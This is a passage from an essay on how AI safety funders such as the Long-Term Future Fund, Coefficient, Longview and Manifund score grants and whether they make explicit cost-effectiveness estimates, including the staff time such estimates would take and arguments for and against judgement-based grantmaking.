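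The managers generally use the score to express how likely an application is to deserve funding. They take less care over applications that are clearly above or below the threshold, so a project worth 100 times the minimum may score no higher than one worth 3 times the minimum. This does little harm when the fund is only deciding whether to make a grant, but it matters more when money is short and the fund has to choose among good applications.

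The managers used the scores to show donors what the fund could pay for at different budgets. They ranked six months of applications by average score, added up the costs from the top down and wrote fictional grants to represent each budget level. With only $100,000 to spend, the fund might still pay $55,000 for a computer scientist to look for new ways that advanced models fail. It might pay $2,000 for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers didn't consider particularly impactful, but only if it had $10 million. The managers acknowledged that scores far from the threshold were imprecise, so the top of this ranking is the least reliable part.

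Some of the managers also make calculations. One guessed that they make explicit calculations for 5–20% of grants. Another had calculated the value of classes of grants, such as websites and stipends for independent researchers, and applied rules of thumb to individual applications.

A third manager preferred to compare each application with a "breakeven" grant, one that only just deserves funding. If the breakeven grant costs $30,000 and an applicant asks for $45,000, the manager considers whether two grants like this one would be better than three breakeven grants. Users of Sempere's comparison app answer much the same question, but the app records their answers.

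Sempere, an outsider, writes that the Long-Term Future Fund tends to spend around an hour per grant. In the fund's 2023 question-and-answer session, someone familiar with its work estimated that it made about 250 grants a year with 1.5 full-time staff. At 2,000 hours per person per year, that is 12 hours per grant, but this time also covers assessing rejected applications. The fund received 878 applications in the year to March 2023, which would leave about 3.4 hours for each, including correspondence and administration. That is consistent with an hour of evaluation. These figures date from 2023 or earlier, and the fund may have changed its methods since.

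### Longview, Manifund and the Cross-Cause Fund

Longview Philanthropy advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. One of its AI programme officers, who posts as aog, wrote in 2025 that Longview uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs a bit from GiveWell's. According to *ai safety funder bulletin*, Longview directed over $60 million that year.

Longview says keeping its fund reports private lets it support confidential and riskier projects. The reports may contain careful estimates, but outsiders don't know what units Longview uses, how its estimates compared with results, or whether it has ever turned down a project because of an estimate.

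Manifund lets individual donors choose which projects to fund. Manifund's Austin Chen said in September 2025 that the platform would probably soon publish some rudimentary estimates for AI safety. It then published the analysis of YouTube channels that he wrote with Marcus Abramovitch. In April 2026, Chen said that Manifund was not preparing anything similar.

Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Fund uses a model to split donations between funds, so estimates do determine how much each fund gets. But its first round distributed less than a thousandth of what Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026. The model also isn't used to choose projects. Longview's grantmakers use their own methods to decide how to spend any money allocated to the Frontier AI Fund.

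There seems to be no public example of any of these funders making or refusing an AI safety grant because of an estimate of its value. Coefficient's new bar and the Long-Term Future Fund's changing threshold must have led to refusals, but both depended mainly on how much money was available.

Coefficient has documented a clearer case in another field. It evaluated a round of grants to groups that raise money for effective charities, estimated an average return of about 5 times the cost, and used the results to help decide which grants to renew. These groups mainly produce donations, which are much easier to measure than progress on alignment.

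### Why there is no GiveWell for AI safety

In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025) asked for public estimates of what AI safety charities achieve. His example was a finding that giving some organisation $10 million would reduce extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%, or 1 to 10 basis points.

Michael Dickens, who helped build Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, answered that nobody could produce such a figure with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Anyone could produce a rough one, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and small changes to the inputs would change the results a lot. He still thought people should make more estimates.

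As an example, Dickens linked to his comparison of ordinary animal advocacy with a test of how AI models treat animals. A contributor to the test replied the same day that it had cost about $30,000, roughly a tenth of what Dickens had assumed. Publishing the estimate exposed the error, just as publishing figures for a YouTube channel led its creator to correct them. People outside a funder can't correct estimates that it keeps private.

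Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and before that at GiveWell, gave other reasons. AI changes so fast that an estimate may soon be out of date. Research topics go in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party can lose much of its value after an election. GiveWell can rely on studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel also thought that few small and medium-sized donors would change their giving in response to estimates.

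That last reason may be getting weaker. 80,000 Hours cites a forecast that staff at Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the companies are publicly traded. Many of these donors will know a lot about AI and may want to choose projects themselves. Others could hire advisers, whose analysis might stay as private as Longview's.

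Part of Chen's explanation was that few people can do this kind of analysis well, and that AI safety is such a small field that evaluators would be publicly criticising people they know. He also thought that Open Philanthropy and Longview had little to gain from publishing, since they would get their money either way and a published analysis could only expose them to criticism. His explanation fits what funders do, but it doesn't show that their private analysis is poor.

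The response to Coefficient's 2023 ranking shows how awkward publication can be. Several commenters wanted to see which grants were in which tier. One said that the charity incubator where they worked was more hesitant to start organisations that would need Coefficient's money without a clear bar for funding. Others replied that readers would mistake a grant's tier for a judgement of the whole organisation, and that asking 100 or more grantees for permission would take senior staff a long time.

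The heads of several organisations offered to have their own tiers published. Linch Zhang volunteered any organisation he might found in future, "but only if the tier is pretty good". If people generally set that condition, a voluntary list will contain mostly good tiers.

In *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’*, Lydia Nottingham (2025) describes trying to evaluate AI safety organisations. She found more than 50, too many to evaluate, so she divided them by how they hoped to help. Some try to stop companies from building or releasing unsafe models, through audits or regulation, while others try to make the models themselves safer. She concentrated on nonprofits trying to make superintelligent AI safer, because outsiders find their work hard to judge. That left 13 organisations, six of which were publicly asking for donations. After about 20 hours, she was still unsure how to rank the six and had not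 estimated the cost-effectiveness of any of them.

Twenty hours is too little to show that the task is impossible, and Nottingham says she might have written something quite different after 100 hours. Part of her difficulty was that she couldn't interpret other funders' decisions. If Open Philanthropy supported one group and not another, she couldn't tell whether it had found something wrong with the second group or the group had never applied.

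She suggested that funders publish their criteria and that Manifund let experts leave quick anonymous verdicts, such as "Right idea, wrong team". These could warn donors about bad projects without naming the critic, but they would be easy to abuse, since an anonymous critic may be a competitor.

Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, doubted that anyone could produce one ranking for everybody. He thought an evaluator might instead describe a few common worldviews and estimate what another $1 million would achieve under each. Donors could then use the estimates that matched their own views. The evaluator would still have to guess the effects of each project, but wouldn't have to decide how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

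### The cost of estimating every grant

Sempere guessed that funders associated with effective altruism made 300 to 1,000 grants a year. His experiment took 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, so evaluating all of them at that rate would take about 780 to 4,900 hours, or the work of half to two full-time people. If each person cost $150,000 a year, the total would be at most $300,000, or 0.03% of Coefficient's planned AI safety spending in 2026. Sempere thought that practice might reduce the time to one hour per grant.

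The work would probably take more staff time than Sempere estimated. He chose participants who already knew something about the grants, and he notes that dividing the work among many people adds coordination time. The estimates were also noisy, and halving their error by averaging would take at least four times as many people, or about eight full-time staff at the upper end of his range.

The size of the grant also affects whether an estimate is worth the time. The Long-Term Future Fund granted about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023, or roughly $3,000 per hour of staff time if it had 1.5 full-time staff. If staff time were its only limit, spending 2.6 to 4.9 hours on an estimate would delay $8,000 to $15,000 of other grants, about a quarter to two-fifths of its average grant of $34,600.

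A Coefficient grantmaker who directs $30 million in 2,000 hours averages $15,000 an hour, so making the same estimate would delay $39,000 to $74,000 in other grants. That is less than 0.4% of a $20 million grant, and the delayed grants can still be made later. A funder in Coefficient's position can therefore easily justify estimates for its largest grants if they have some chance of improving the decision.

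### Whether judgement is enough

Speed is a good reason to decide some grants by judgement alone. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and needed money to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought a slower process would probably have lost them. Taking a week to refine an estimate could have done more harm than good.

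Evaluating proposals is also only part of a funder's work. Jake Mendel, a programme officer at Coefficient, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* that he spends most of his time getting better proposals, for example by persuading researchers to work on safety. A calculation can help him choose among the proposals he has, but he can't use it to find the researcher who would have written a better one. But he also calls his team's strategy "currently underdeveloped", and rough estimates could help a team decide which researchers to look for.

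New projects often have no results to calculate from, so funders base the decision on the people running them. Coefficient first funded the programme that became MATS in 2019, giving it $250,000 when it was a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme now trains about 100 people at a time, several times a year. An estimate based only on the first cohort would have missed most of that growth, although an evaluator could have included a small chance that the programme would become very large.

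One well-known success doesn't show that grantmakers have good judgement. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post said the organisation's old grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight. To find out how often such grants succeed, a funder would need to write down what it expected from each one and compare that with the results. The global health staff could do this with the tuberculosis trial because they had recorded specific estimates, a 40% chance of success and a one-year speed-up, rather than just calling it promising.

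Deciding without numbers also hides inconsistency. When Sempere's judges gave numbers, anyone could see that they contradicted themselves. Their unquantified judgements were probably no more consistent, but nobody could have measured that. A grantmaker may favour one project and later a similar but worse one without ever comparing the two.

The need to decide quickly is a weaker argument against rough estimates than against detailed models. The Long-Term Future Fund manager who compares applications with a breakeven grant has already done most of the thinking, and writing down "about twice as good as breakeven" would take a minute. A few years later, the fund could check whether the projects it had rated higher had done better, at least on results it can observe, such as papers and careers.

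The adviser to AI safety donors who proposed the future-improvement scale thinks funders lose a lot by not using numbers, and calls the surrounding grantmaking "only partially moneyball-pilled" (after *Moneyball*, a book about a baseball team that chose players by their statistics). One of the adviser's examples is a candidate for the US House of Representatives who champions AI safety. If a win would improve the future by 0.25%, and $1 million raises the chance of winning by 6 percentage points, the donation improves the future by an expected 0.015%. At the adviser's 1x rate, $1 million buys 0.0002%, so the campaign scores 75x. Another dollar for AI safety nonprofits scores 1x in a similar illustration.

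Even quite large errors might not erase a 75-fold gap, but some of the numbers in these illustrations are placeholders, and the adviser sets a different bar for political donations because money for them is scarcer. If most people choose inputs as badly as the adviser thinks, asking every grantmaker for estimates would mostly add noise, and funders would first have to find out whose estimates to trust. Outsiders can't settle this from the adviser's own work while the key conversion numbers stay private.

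In 2022, Sempere was surprised at how few people it would take to evaluate every grant. He has since become more pessimistic. When he finally published his work for SoGive in July 2026, he wrote that he could no longer produce such work, because he had lost the "youthful innocence" to think it worth the effort given how funding institutions behave. Making estimates easier to produce won't answer this objection, because an estimate is of little use to a funder who would make the same grants without it.
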